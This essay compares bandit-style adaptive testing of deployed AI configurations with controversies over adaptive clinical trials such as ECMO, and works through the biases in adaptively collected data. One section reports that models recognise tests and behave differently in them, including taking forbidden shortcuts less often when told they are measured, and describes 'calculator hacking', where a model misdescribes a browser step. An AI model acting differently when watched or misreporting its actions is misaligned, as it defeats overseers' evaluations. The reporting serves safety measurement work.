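# Bandit-based safety testing of deployed AI: lessons from the controversies over adaptive clinical trials

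## How adaptive allocation works in trials and in AI deployment

Adaptive allocation changes participants' chances of receiving each option in an experiment as results come in. In some clinical trials, if one of two drugs seems to be helping more patients, the next patient becomes more likely to get that drug. Software companies do the same with website visitors, and they can do it with users of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, sending more of them to whichever version seems to be doing better. The method is attractive because keeping half the participants on the worse option until the experiment ends looks wasteful, and in medicine it can look unethical.

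Statisticians have argued about the method for decades. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) collects some of their verdicts. Some say adaptive designs are often both more efficient and more ethical than a balanced split, while others advise anyone who hears the idea proposed for a trial to "Just Say No". The method is still rarely used in clinical trials but has become very popular in machine learning, so the people who use it most are largely not the ones who have argued longest about what can go wrong.

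### From fixed splits to bandits

An ordinary clinical trial sets each patient's chance of receiving each treatment in advance. Suppose doctors want to compare a new drug with the standard one in 200 patients who have the same illness. Each drug is an arm of the trial, one of the options under comparison. A computer assigns patients at random, and the allocation probability (the chance that the next patient goes to a given arm) stays at one half for each drug, whatever the results. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, severity and all unrecorded characteristics. Because the standard arm recruits over the same months as the new one, it serves as a concurrent control, so a bad winter that makes patients sicker affects both arms.

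Two probabilities describe how reliable the conclusion of such a trial is. The type I error rate is the probability of declaring a difference between arms that do not differ, and trials meant to settle a question for regulators usually limit it to 5 or 2.5 percent. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. A trial can also misestimate the size of the difference, and its estimates are biased if they tend to err in one direction.

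Response-adaptive randomisation assigns patients to treatments at random but changes the probabilities as outcomes come in. Robertson and colleagues write π(k, i) for the probability that patient i receives treatment k. This is constant in a fixed design, but in a response-adaptive design it depends on all the assignments and outcomes up to patient i − 1. It always stays above zero, so no arm closes completely. In *Adaptive trial designs*, Kairalla, Coffey and colleagues (2012) insist that the rule for turning outcomes into probabilities must be set before the trial begins, because statisticians can simulate a design's error rates only if they know how it will adapt. They describe the ethical motive as raising each participant's chance of getting the treatment that looks best at the time. They also note that later patients are more likely to get the favoured treatment, so if the sickest enrol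 at once and healthier people wait, the favoured arm fills up with healthier people and looks even better.

Adaptive allocation goes back to 1933, when William R. Thompson of Yale University published a paper in *Biometrika* on how to judge which of two unknown probabilities is larger, with medical treatments in mind. From a few results on each of two treatments, he calculated the probability that one was better than the other, assuming that every possible success rate was equally likely beforehand. He proposed that the share of patients on a treatment should follow that probability. The usual alternative was to wait for conclusive evidence while giving many patients the treatment that was probably worse. Robertson and colleagues think this was the first adaptive design proposed. It had little influence on practice for half a century, and one of the earliest trials to use adaptive odds, the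 ECMO trial in critically ill babies in the 1980s, turned more doctors against the method than it persuaded.

Mathematicians study the difficulty underlying adaptive allocation as the bandit problem. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits", hence the term "arm"), each with its own unknown payout rate. The gambler can put each coin into the machine that has paid best so far or into a less familiar one that might pay better. The payout is called the reward, and it guides allocation. In a trial the reward might be survival, and in a chat product it might be a thumbs-up. A bandit algorithm is a rule for repeatedly choosing among arms to collect as much reward as possible while learning which arm is best. A trial, by contrast, gives up some benefit to its own patients to get a reliable comparison for future patients. A bandit algorithm compares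 arms only as much as it needs to keep collecting reward, because a precise estimate for a losing arm adds nothing to the total.

### Thompson sampling, step by step

Thompson sampling, the best-known bandit algorithm, comes directly from the 1933 paper. It gives each arm an allocation probability equal to the current probability that the arm is the best. Suppose two versions of a customer-service chatbot, A and B, have each handled ten requests, and a request counts as a success if the user marks the problem as solved. A has 8 successes and 2 failures, and B has 6 successes and 4 failures.

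Before any results come in, the algorithm treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for both versions. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and write it Beta(1, 1), after the beta distributions, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) sets out the updating rule, in which each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. After ten results each, A's curve is Beta(9, 3) and B's is Beta(7, 5). The mean of a Beta(α, β) curve is α/(α + β), which is 75 percent for A and 58 percent for B. With so few results, both curves are wide and they overlap a good deal.

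When the next request arrives, the algorithm draws a random success rate from A's curve and another from B's, and sends the request to the version with the higher draw. The chance that a draw from Beta(9, 3) exceeds a draw from Beta(7, 5) is 0.819, which is also the probability that A is better, given the prior and the twenty results. The random draws therefore send about 82 percent of the next traffic to A and 18 percent to B, without anyone having to calculate that probability. The algorithm then adds the new result to the counts and repeats the process. If the next request goes to A and fails, A's curve becomes Beta(9, 4) and its share drops to 72 percent. If the request succeeds, A's share rises to 85 percent.

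A greedy rule, which always picks the current leader, would send all of this traffic to A. If A's lead were luck, the mistake could last as long as A's average stayed above B's, and B might never get another request. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) illustrates the difference with an example in which Thompson sampling gives three arms roughly 82, 0 and 18 percent of the traffic. The second arm gets almost none because the data have nearly ruled it out as the best. The third also trails the first, but there is so little evidence about it that it may still be the best.

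As results accumulate, the curves narrow and the split becomes more lopsided. *TSEC* (2021), a paper on online experiments, describes this as exploration giving way to exploitation. Suppose A and B keep the same success rates over ten times as much data, with 80 successes out of 100 for A and 60 out of 100 for B. The probability that A is better is then about 0.999, and B gets roughly one request in a thousand. That is the right split for collecting successes, but it provides little data for estimating how often B gives out another customer's address.

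### What the arms are, and four ways to test them

In AI deployment, each arm is a configuration, meaning one complete version of a deployed system. A configuration includes the model weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words), tools such as web search, the settings, and the serving route that a request takes through the company's machines. Changing any of these makes a new configuration, even if the product's name stays the same. Together AI's *A/B test models in production* (2026), a guide from a company that hosts models for others, gives the example of a full-precision model running against three quantised variants, which are copies whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory. These are four arms in an experiment, although customers might well regard them all as one model.

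Developers can test a new configuration on live traffic in several ways. A shadow test sends the candidate copies of real requests and discards its answers. This is good for finding crashes and delays, but it cannot show whether users would be better off, because no user acts on the answers. A canary release gives the candidate a small share of real users, perhaps 5 percent, while engineers watch for trouble and stand ready to withdraw it. An A/B test compares arms by randomly assigning users or requests to them in fixed proportions. Together AI keeps these proportions independent of how many machines each arm has, since a split that changed with server capacity would distort the comparison. In the company's demonstration, a planned 5 percent share came out at 4.7 percent of 1,330 requests. A bandit uses an algorithm to change the shares continually in response to the reward.

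These categories overlap. Together AI recommends starting a candidate at 5 percent of traffic, raising it to 20 percent if it passes, and then to 50. Each stage is an A/B test, but the sequence is adaptive because the later shares depend on the earlier results. It makes little statistical difference that a person sets the shares rather than an algorithm. An analyst who pools the three stages as if they were one fixed split will face some of the problems of analyzing data from a bandit.

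Whether a system allocates users or requests also matters. A trial assigns each patient to an arm once. Together AI's router keeps a user in the same arm only if the developer attaches a stable identifier to each request. Otherwise, the same person may get arm A for one question and arm B for the follow-up.

### Why test on real users at all?

Developers test models extensively before release, but this testing misses some problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three causes. Test suites cover too few of the ways people use a model. Their prompts are deliberately unrepresentative, chosen because they are likely to provoke failures. And models can often tell a test from real use. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts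 from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were mostly mundane, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt opened with a line explaining that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). peralice spent a couple of days on this single task and calls the result tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures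 for the related model Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about which way those choices went.

Models do not always behave better in tests than in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' handling of warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a right one. A laboratory test may therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves in deployment,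 and developers cannot correct the score by subtracting a known error.

As a partial remedy, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off before a reply, and have an unreleased model write the reply instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the resulting forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, however, was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and old conversations can't show what people will start to ask of a more capable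 model.

For these reasons OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, as it explains in *How we measure alignment* (2026). But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Still, some facts about a configuration emerge only in use. That is a reason to expose users to it carefully, but preferring a bandit to a fixed split needs a separate justification.

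### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Adaptive allocation is tempting in clinical trials and AI deployment for the same reasons. People receive the options before anyone knows for certain which is better, and results arrive one after another, so later participants can benefit from what happened to earlier ones.

The most obvious difference between trials and AI deployment is scale. A trial may take years to recruit a few hundred patients, and a fixed split assigns many of them to the worse arm before there is enough evidence to identify it. A chatbot that handles a thousand requests a minute can collect 10,000 results for each of two arms in twenty minutes. If the outcome is common and quick to observe, a fixed test will end before a bandit could have spared many people the worse arm. In such cases the ethical argument for adapting is weaker in AI than in medicine, although a small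 share of users can still be a lot of people (5 percent of a million is 50,000).

A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI configuration may change within a week because developers rewrite system prompts and replace tools while the product is running. For the typical category of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more within a single release than between successive releases. They caution that prompt updates and other adjustments complicate this comparison, but those adjustments are part of the problem an experimenter faces.

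Trials and AI deployments also differ in the quality of the outcomes they measure. Death is an unambiguous outcome in a trial, but a thumbs-up for an AI response, which arrives within seconds, may mean very little. Someone who gets wrong but confident tax advice may be delighted with it until they learn of the error. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o that had done well on signals of this kind. Robertson and colleagues point out that most of the theory of response-adaptive trials assumes each patient's outcome is known before the next patient needs treatment. An AI developer can easily satisfy that assumption, but often only by choosing a reward that doesn't closely track what matters.

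Together AI can return every user to the old configuration in about a minute, an advantage over surgeons, who cannot take back an operation. But this reverses only the assignment and does not restore any files a bad configuration has already deleted.

Using bandits to test deployed AI raises three questions. The first is whether adaptive allocation biases estimates of a system's reliability. In the chatbot example, a run of bad luck cuts B's traffic, and B's recorded average may then stay too low because few new results come in to correct it. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each observation by the probability with which it was collected. A result collected when B has an 18 percent share of traffic then counts about 5.6 times. If B's share is one in a thousand, each result counts a thousand times, and a single odd one can swing the whole estimate.

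Bandits can also hide rare harms. A harm outcome is an injury or failure counted separately from the reward, and Thompson sampling does not respond to it unless someone builds it in. If B seriously harms one user in 10,000 but receives only 1,000 of the next million requests, the most likely number of recorded cases is zero. If A, the popular version, does harm at the same rate instead, about a hundred people suffer it while the reward still looks excellent.

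When a bandit changes its allocation, drift can look like a difference in quality. Drift is change over time in the users, the tasks or the system itself that alters outcomes in every arm. Suppose A and B are equally good, and both succeed on 60 percent of weekday requests and 80 percent of weekend requests, which are easier. The algorithm splits 1,000 weekday requests evenly. After a lucky streak for A, it sends A 82 percent of 1,000 weekend requests. A's overall success rate is then 72 percent and B's is 65 percent, because A received more of the easier requests.

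## Completed adaptive trials, from ECMO to REMAP-CAP

The most disputed use of adaptive allocation in medicine was a trial at the University of Michigan between October 1982 and April 1984. Doctors compared two treatments for newborns whose lungs were failing. One was conventional intensive care with a mechanical ventilator. The other was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a modified heart-lung machine drains blood from the baby, adds oxygen and pumps it back so that the lungs can rest.

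Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, admitted only babies they judged to have at least an 80 percent chance of dying on conventional care. They expected ECMO to save most of them, because 28 of 40 dying babies of similar weight had survived on it in earlier, uncontrolled use. They wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies.

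### The Michigan urn

Their compromise was the randomised play-the-winner rule. In an older, deterministic version, the next patient got the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. L. J. Wei and S. Durham added randomness in 1978 by basing each assignment on a draw from an urn. The Michigan urn began with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball. For each baby, the trial's statisticians drew a ball at random to choose the treatment, then put it back. When they learned the outcome, usually within days, they added an ECMO ball if the baby had survived on ECMO or died on conventional care, and a conventional ball if the baby had died on ECMO or survived on conventional care. Once they had added ten balls of one kind, they would stop randomising and assign all later babies to that treatment.

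| Baby | ECMO balls to conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | ECMO | survived |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | conventional | died |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | ECMO | survived |
| 4 to 10 | from 4 to 1, up to 10 to 1 | 80% rising to 91% | ECMO | all survived |
| 11 and 12 | no draw | not random | ECMO | both survived |

The ECMO trial randomised only ten babies, nine to ECMO and one to conventional care. The stopping rule took effect after the tenth, and the doctors gave ECMO to the last two without randomising them. The usual summary of eleven survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional care includes those two, and the trial's own abstract describes all eleven as randomly chosen.

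Having only one control baby was not especially bad luck. Suppose that ECMO always worked and conventional care never did. Every outcome would then add an ECMO ball, and the chance of conventional care would fall from 1/2 for the first baby to 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. On average, about two of the first ten babies would be controls, and the probability of getting one or none is 36 percent. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have cut that probability to about 13 percent.

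### Why the result convinced few

Ware (1989) points out in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that the one control baby was also the sickest in the study and might have died on either treatment. The case for ECMO therefore rested on the belief that such babies nearly always died without it. Bartlett and colleagues calculated a probability of 1.0 that ECMO was the better treatment, but they assumed 90 percent mortality on conventional care. Meanwhile, another hospital reported that 15 babies with a similar lung condition had all survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation.

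The planners also designed the trial to have a high probability of picking the better treatment if the two differed greatly but, unusually, set no limit on false alarms. Ware and a colleague, Michael Epstein, objected that if the treatments had been equally good, the trial would still have picked ECMO as better half the time, a type I error rate of 50 percent.

Even the strength of the evidence from the twelve babies was unclear. Proschan and Evans (2020), in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, cite two p-values for it, 0.62 and 0.051. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatments do not differ.) The first takes the group sizes of eleven and one as given, as standard tests do. But in an urn trial the group sizes are also evidence, because ECMO received so many babies only as babies on it kept surviving. The second p-value takes this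 into account. An analyst who runs a standard test on data from a bandit algorithm also takes the group sizes as given.

The trial's definition of success was another problem. The trial counted a baby as a success once the lungs had recovered, but three of the eleven ECMO survivors died after leaving hospital. One had a defect in the blood vessels that doctors had at first missed, and another had a muscle disease. The third died at 18 months, having suffered severe brain damage from a haemorrhage while on ECMO, which requires drugs that prevent clotting. Only this last death suggests that the treatment itself did harm, and one case is weak evidence. None of the three deaths changed the urn's odds, because the trial had already counted each baby as a success.

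### The second and third ECMO trials

Ware and his medical colleagues in Boston thought the Michigan evidence too weak to justify routine use of ECMO, but they also worried about assigning babies in a fixed ratio throughout a trial. Their trial began in 1986 by randomising babies with equal odds between the two treatments, in balanced blocks of four. When either arm reached its fourth death, randomisation would stop and every later baby would get the other treatment.

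In the randomised phase, all nine ECMO babies survived and four of the ten on conventional care died. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 survived. Ware concluded that ECMO improved survival. The randomised phase alone gave a p-value of 0.054, and a tenth surviving ECMO baby would have lowered it to 0.043.

The second phase had no concurrent controls, and its 20 babies differed from the nine given ECMO in the first phase. They were older at entry, at 34 hours on average against 20, and 15 of them had been born at other hospitals, compared with four of the nine. All four babies who died on conventional care had also been born elsewhere, so the higher proportion of such babies probably made the later group harder to save, if anything. Ware could make that argument only because the records included place of birth, and a change in some unrecorded characteristic would have gone unnoticed.

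The trial also undermined the historical figures. Of 13 comparable babies treated at the two Boston hospitals in 1982 and 1983, 11 (85 percent) had died, compared with 40 percent of those given conventional care in the trial. Ware acknowledges that his team had found the 13 by searching old records for a high-mortality group, which tends to exaggerate the danger. The statistician Donald Berry replied in a published comment on the paper that the Michigan babies had generally been sicker than the Boston ones, so Boston's lower death rate did not refute Michigan's assumption.

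A much larger trial in the United Kingdom used conventional randomisation. In 1996 its investigators reported that 30 of 93 babies allocated to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of 92 allocated to conventional care. Survival was therefore 68 percent with ECMO and 41 percent without it, compared with 100 percent and zero in Michigan. The Michigan results favoured the right treatment but gave a very poor estimate of its advantage. The UK babies and hospitals were different, but the Michigan estimate was unusable in any case because it relied on a single control. ECMO later became standard practice for newborns, according to *The Story of ECMO* (2024).

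### Did the urn fail?

The urn assigned nine of the ten randomised babies to ECMO, which proved the better treatment. An even split would have assigned five. At the UK death rates, moving those four babies from conventional care to ECMO would prevent about one death. At the death rates the Michigan doctors expected, 10 percent with ECMO and 90 percent with conventional care, it would prevent about three. Berry argued that the Michigan results and the historical records together already showed a clear benefit in 1985, and that Ware's team acted unethically in randomising further babies to conventional care.

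But any count of the babies spared conventional care should also account for the later trials, which were run because the first left many doctors unconvinced. Ten more babies received conventional care in Boston, four of whom died, and the UK trial allocated another 92 to it. Nobody can show that a better-balanced first trial would have made the later ones unnecessary. If the difference in survival had been as large as the Michigan team believed, ten babies split evenly might have been enough, because five survivors on ECMO and five deaths on conventional care would give a p-value of 0.008. With the smaller difference found in the UK, ten babies would probably have been too few under any design.

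The most defensible criticism is of the ECMO trial's urn, which began with two balls, so the allocation odds could reach three to one after two babies. Proschan and Evans, who oppose adaptive allocation generally, note that its supporters also think this scheme was too volatile. Robertson and colleagues complain that critics still cite the trial against all adaptive allocation methods, most of which behave quite differently.

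### Adaptive odds inside larger designs

The controversy discouraged doctors from using adaptive allocation for about twenty years. One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which also used a play-the-winner urn but began with a burn-in, an initial period of equal allocation. In each of the trial's two patient groups, the first six patients received the drug or a placebo in equal numbers before outcomes could affect the odds. Because depression lifts slowly, the investigators updated the urn using early improvement in symptom scores instead of waiting for the final result. The burn-in addressed the worst fault of the Michigan design, but it meant that the early patients didn't benefit from adaptation.

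Prominent cancer trials that brought back adaptive odds combined them with other design features. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial that reported in 2011, tested four drug treatments in patients whose tumours fell into five groups according to their biomarkers (measurable features such as gene mutations). It allocated the first 97 patients equally and the next 158 adaptively, using a statistical model that shared information among the groups. A drug's odds could therefore rise in one group while falling in another. Across the trial, 46 percent of patients had their disease under control after eight weeks. Without a parallel trial that used fixed odds, this figure cannot show whether the changing odds helped anyone.

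I-SPY 2, which tests drugs given before breast cancer surgery, also adapts the odds of receiving each treatment separately by tumour type. According to Robertson and colleagues, its main feature is arguably its procedure for dropping drugs, adding new ones and "graduating" those that look good enough for a larger trial. Neratinib graduated for one tumour type, in which an estimated 56 percent of patients on the drug and 33 percent on the control treatment had no invasive cancer left at surgery.

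Proschan and Evans use the same comparison as a warning. Of the 115 neratinib patients, 65 (57 percent) had tumours positive for HER2, a protein that affects how a cancer behaves and responds to treatment, compared with 22 of the 78 controls (28 percent). They say that conventional randomisation rarely produces such a large imbalance. It is less alarming here because a rule that sets odds by tumour type is supposed to give a promising drug more of the patients it seems to suit. Comparing patients within one tumour type can still be fair, but comparing all 115 patients with all 78 controls would mix the effect of the drug with the effect of the tumours.

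REMAP-CAP tests several kinds of treatment at once in patients with severe pneumonia, and during the pandemic its investigators extended it to COVID-19. In 2021 they reported on tocilizumab, a drug that reduces inflammation. In-hospital deaths were 28 percent among the 353 patients given the drug and 36 percent among the 402 controls. The groups were similar in size, so the result did not depend on assigning most patients to the better treatment. It owed more to a large network of hospitals that was already recruiting, and to a rule for declaring success once the probability of benefit passed 99 percent. RECOVERY, a British trial, had already shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced COVID-19 deaths. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* (Sirkis, Jones and Bowden, 2022) describes dexamethasone as the first treatment to do so in a randomised trial. RECOVERY kept its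 randomisation odds fixed, so rapid answers in a pandemic evidently did not require adaptive odds.

### How much the adaptive odds contributed

No completed trial isolates the effect of its allocation rule, but the trials' designs give some indication of it. Trials such as BATTLE, I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP can also stop early, drop arms, and match treatments to types of patient. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) accept in *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on their review, that adaptive odds alone may not give the best design. They also report the statistician Christopher Jennison's finding that, in a trial with early stopping, a fixed three-to-two split can perform about as well as adaptive odds.

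The size of the control arm also matters. *Response Adaptive Randomization* (Viele, 2026) works through an example with 500 patients, four new treatments and a control. With 100 patients in each arm, the variance of the estimated difference between a new treatment and the control is proportional to 1/100 + 1/100, or 0.0200. If an adaptive rule instead puts 300 patients on the best new treatment and only 50 on the control, the comparison includes 350 patients instead of 200, but the variance is higher, proportional to 1/300 + 1/50, or 0.0233. Recent trials therefore tend to hold the control share steady or raise it, and take patients only from the weaker new treatments. A two-arm trial can't do this, because adding patients to the new treatment takes them from the control.

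*Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest set of completed trials, 65 that were planned with adaptive odds between 1985 and October 2023. More than 85 percent included at least one other adaptation, and 57 had a burn-in, typically covering the first fifth of patients. Trials that were not open-ended platforms enrolled an average of 22 percent fewer patients than planned.

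That saving is weak evidence for adaptive allocation. Changing the allocation odds does not end a trial, so most of the saving probably came from stopping rules, which also work with fixed odds. Wilson and colleagues compared actual with planned enrolment, so a trial that closed because it could not find patients would also count as a saving. Their finding that no trial over-allocated patients to ineffective arms also rests on few results. Of the 64 sets of results they examined, the question did not apply to 47 and the answer was unclear for three. In the other 14, the more effective arms had received more patients.

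Only four of the 65 trials fed safety data into the allocation rule. Most of the others relied on the people monitoring the trial to catch a treatment that worked well but injured patients.

### The dispute during COVID-19

Proschan and Evans published their case against the method in March 2020, as researchers were hurrying to design COVID-19 trials. Their main concern was drift, which they call a temporal trend. In their example of 20 patients, nine of the first ten receive a new treatment, but only one of the next ten does. Nearly all the treated patients come early and nearly all the controls late, so any change in the disease or its care looks like an effect of the treatment. The analyst can avoid this by comparing the arms within each half and averaging the results. But the variance within each half is proportional to 1/9 + 1/1, compared with 1/5 + 1/5 for an even split, so the trial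 needs about 2.8 times as many patients for the same power.

The danger is clear in trials for infectious diseases, where new variants may spread, doctors may learn to treat the disease better, and a vaccine may make cases milder before the trial ends. Proschan and Evans add that a long run of assignments to one arm lets staff guess which treatment is winning. A doctor might then delay enrolling a patient until the favoured treatment seems likely to be assigned. They accept that a burn-in, an initial period with fixed assignment probabilities, makes adaptive trials safer, but they would keep the probabilities fixed "for the entire trial".

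Sofía Villar, David Robertson and William Rosenberger replied in the same journal in 2021, with a title warning against overgeneralising. Villar makes the case again in *A historical note* (in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), which traces the dispute to a 2011 article by Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin. Korn and Freidlin simulated one adaptive rule in two-arm trials without early stopping and found little or no benefit to patients. Villar argues that a different rule, outcome or stopping plan could change that conclusion.

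Zhu and colleagues offer a counterexample, though the gain is small. With success rates of 20 and 35 percent, their preferred rule needed 210 patients to reach 80 percent power, against 219 for an even split, and produced 150 treatment failures instead of 159. The failure rate among participants fell only from about 73 to 71 percent, so most of the nine avoided failures came from enrolling nine fewer patients, who would still have needed treatment outside the trial.

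The reply is right that a verdict on one rule does not apply to all of them. The warning about drift is harder to dismiss, because it applies whenever the allocation odds change over time and the analyst pools the results. The usual remedy, which Viele describes, is to include the time period in the statistical model. This works if time shifts outcomes equally in every arm. However, Wilson and colleagues found that none of the 37 single trials with results had adjusted for time trends, and only 8 of 27 reports from platform trials clearly had.

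### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive allocation is now an established but uncommon option. In a September 2026 editorial, Robertson and colleagues describe three recent reviews that counted 19, 39 and 65 trials, using different search methods and criteria. Adaptive trials have also contributed pivotal evidence for drug approvals, including lemborexant for insomnia and lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease. ICH E20, the international guidance on adaptive designs for drug regulators, is in draft. Yet *Response-adaptive randomization with imperfect intermediate endpoints* (2026) calls the method controversial "even in the best circumstances", meaning when the main outcome can be observed quickly.

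Trial designers have become more selective about when to use adaptive odds. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide from October 2025, suggests that fixed or tightly restricted allocation may be preferable with two arms. When several new treatments are compared with one control, it favours assigning a relatively high, fixed share of patients to the control and using adaptive odds among the treatments. Viele's firm, Berry Consultants, designs adaptive trials but generally avoids adaptive odds with two arms. It made an exception for PROSpect, a trial of breathing support for critically ill children, because the investigators gave special weight to the interests of the children taking part, much as the Michigan doctors had done with newborns.

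Viele is also less keen than he was on adaptive odds with several arms. In simulations he ran with colleagues, designs that dropped the arms least likely to be the best, and kept the odds constant among the rest, did about as well. He warns against generalising from those examples, but he now often sees little reason to choose adaptive odds, even though his business includes selling that more complicated method.

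### What one run can show

A completed trial is a single run of its allocation rule. The Michigan urn could have assigned three or four babies to the control group, and the trial might then have been remembered as a modest success for the method. The 36 percent chance of getting one control baby or none comes from the rule and an assumption about survival, and could not have been calculated from the twelve babies' results alone. Similarly, a trial that ends with most patients on the better treatment does not show how often its rule would have sent most of them to the worse one. Statisticians estimate that risk by simulation.

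Combining the completed trials does not show how reliably adaptive designs find the better treatment, because the trials used different rules on different diseases, and usually no one knows which treatment was truly better. ECMO is unusual because a larger trial with fixed randomization odds later tested it independently. When the adaptive trial is the only evidence about a treatment, a wrong result can look the same as a right one.

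Completed trials reveal practical problems that a simulation would include only if its author had thought of them. Before the Boston trial, nobody knew that conventional care would do much better than old records suggested, or that the babies in its second phase would be older. Reports often omit the details needed to learn from such surprises. Only 14 of the 64 sets of results that Wilson and colleagues examined gave the allocation ratios over time.

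Unlike hospitals, AI developers can put the same configuration in both arms, run the allocation rule on live traffic many times, and count how often it identifies one arm as better. This measures the false alarm rate directly under real patterns of use, but not how well the rule would detect a worse configuration.

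## Mathematical results on biased estimates

If the allocation rule is simple enough, one can calculate the expected value of an estimate exactly by listing every possible run and weighting each run's estimate by its probability. This shows that the ordinary average of an arm's results tends to be too low when those results decide how much more data the arm gets.

### Two draws from one arm

Suppose a configuration succeeds on half of all requests. An experimenter sends it one request, and sends a second only if the first succeeds. Half of all runs end after one failure, with a recorded success rate of 0. A quarter end with two successes, a rate of 1, and a quarter end with a success and then a failure, a rate of 0.5. The expected recorded rate is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5.

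The individual results are unbiased. Over 1,000 such runs, the experimenter would send about 1,500 requests, and about 750 would succeed. The bias appears only when the experimenter divides successes by requests within each run. A run that starts with a success gets another request, which on average pulls its success rate down towards 50 percent, while a run that starts with a failure never gets the request that might have pulled its rate up. Pooling a thousand runs would give the right answer, but a developer testing a configuration usually has only one run.

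Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that most common bandit algorithms also bias the arms' averages downward. Their theorem has two conditions. The first, which they call Exploit, is that if the algorithm picks an arm, it would also have picked it had that arm's average so far been higher and everything else the same. The second, needed only with three or more arms, is that when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's results do not influence which other arm it picks. If both hold, then at any point fixed in advance the expected average of every arm is at or below its true mean, and equals it only if the arm's results do not affect how often the algorithm samples it. Greedy rules and Thompson sampling meet both conditions.

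The bias differs between arms, so it does not cancel out when they are compared. Nie and colleagues work out a case in which arms A and B get one request each and the third request goes to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. If the true success rates are a and b, A's average is too low by a(1 − a)b/2 and B's by b(1 − b)(1 − a)/2, in expectation. With true rates of 90 and 80 percent, the expected averages are 86.4 and 79.2 percent. The better arm is underestimated by more, which shrinks the expected gap from 10 points to 7.2.

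### Stopping and choosing push the other way

The theorem covers an arm and a time that are both chosen in advance. Real experiments often end when the results look convincing, and people then report on the winning arm. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) objects that the earlier paper's title could mislead practitioners for this reason, and treats sampling, stopping and choosing which arm to report as separate sources of bias.

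For an arm fixed in advance, they show that the bias of its average equals

−Cov(average, number of observations) / expected number of observations.

When high averages tend to go with many observations, the covariance is positive and the average is biased downward. In the two-draw example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of requests is 1.5, which gives a bias of −0.125, the expected average of 0.375 minus the true rate of 0.5. Stopping on a good result makes the bias positive, because runs with high averages are then shorter. If an experimenter sends requests until the first success, the expected recorded rate is μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the true rate. For a true rate of 50 percent, this is 69 percent.

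Choosing the configuration with the highest recorded success rate also biases the estimate of that rate upward, even if the experimenter neither adapts the allocation nor stops early. If ten configurations each have a true success rate of 60 percent and receive 1,000 requests each, the highest recorded rate will be about 62.4 percent on average. The table compares the three sources of bias using the smallest possible example of each, with arms that all succeed half the time.

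| What the experimenter does | Expected recorded success rate | Expected recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a second request only after a success | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Stops at the first success | 69.3% | 30.7% |
| Tries two arms once each and reports the better | 75% | 25% |

Adaptive sampling by itself thus makes a system look less reliable than it is, which errs on the side of caution in a safety test. Stopping when results look good and reporting the result of the best performer both make a system look more reliable than it is. The direction of the bias also depends on which results trigger stopping. If a team tests until the first serious failure and estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of requests, its estimate will be too high on average. For a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected estimate is nearly 7 in 1,000.

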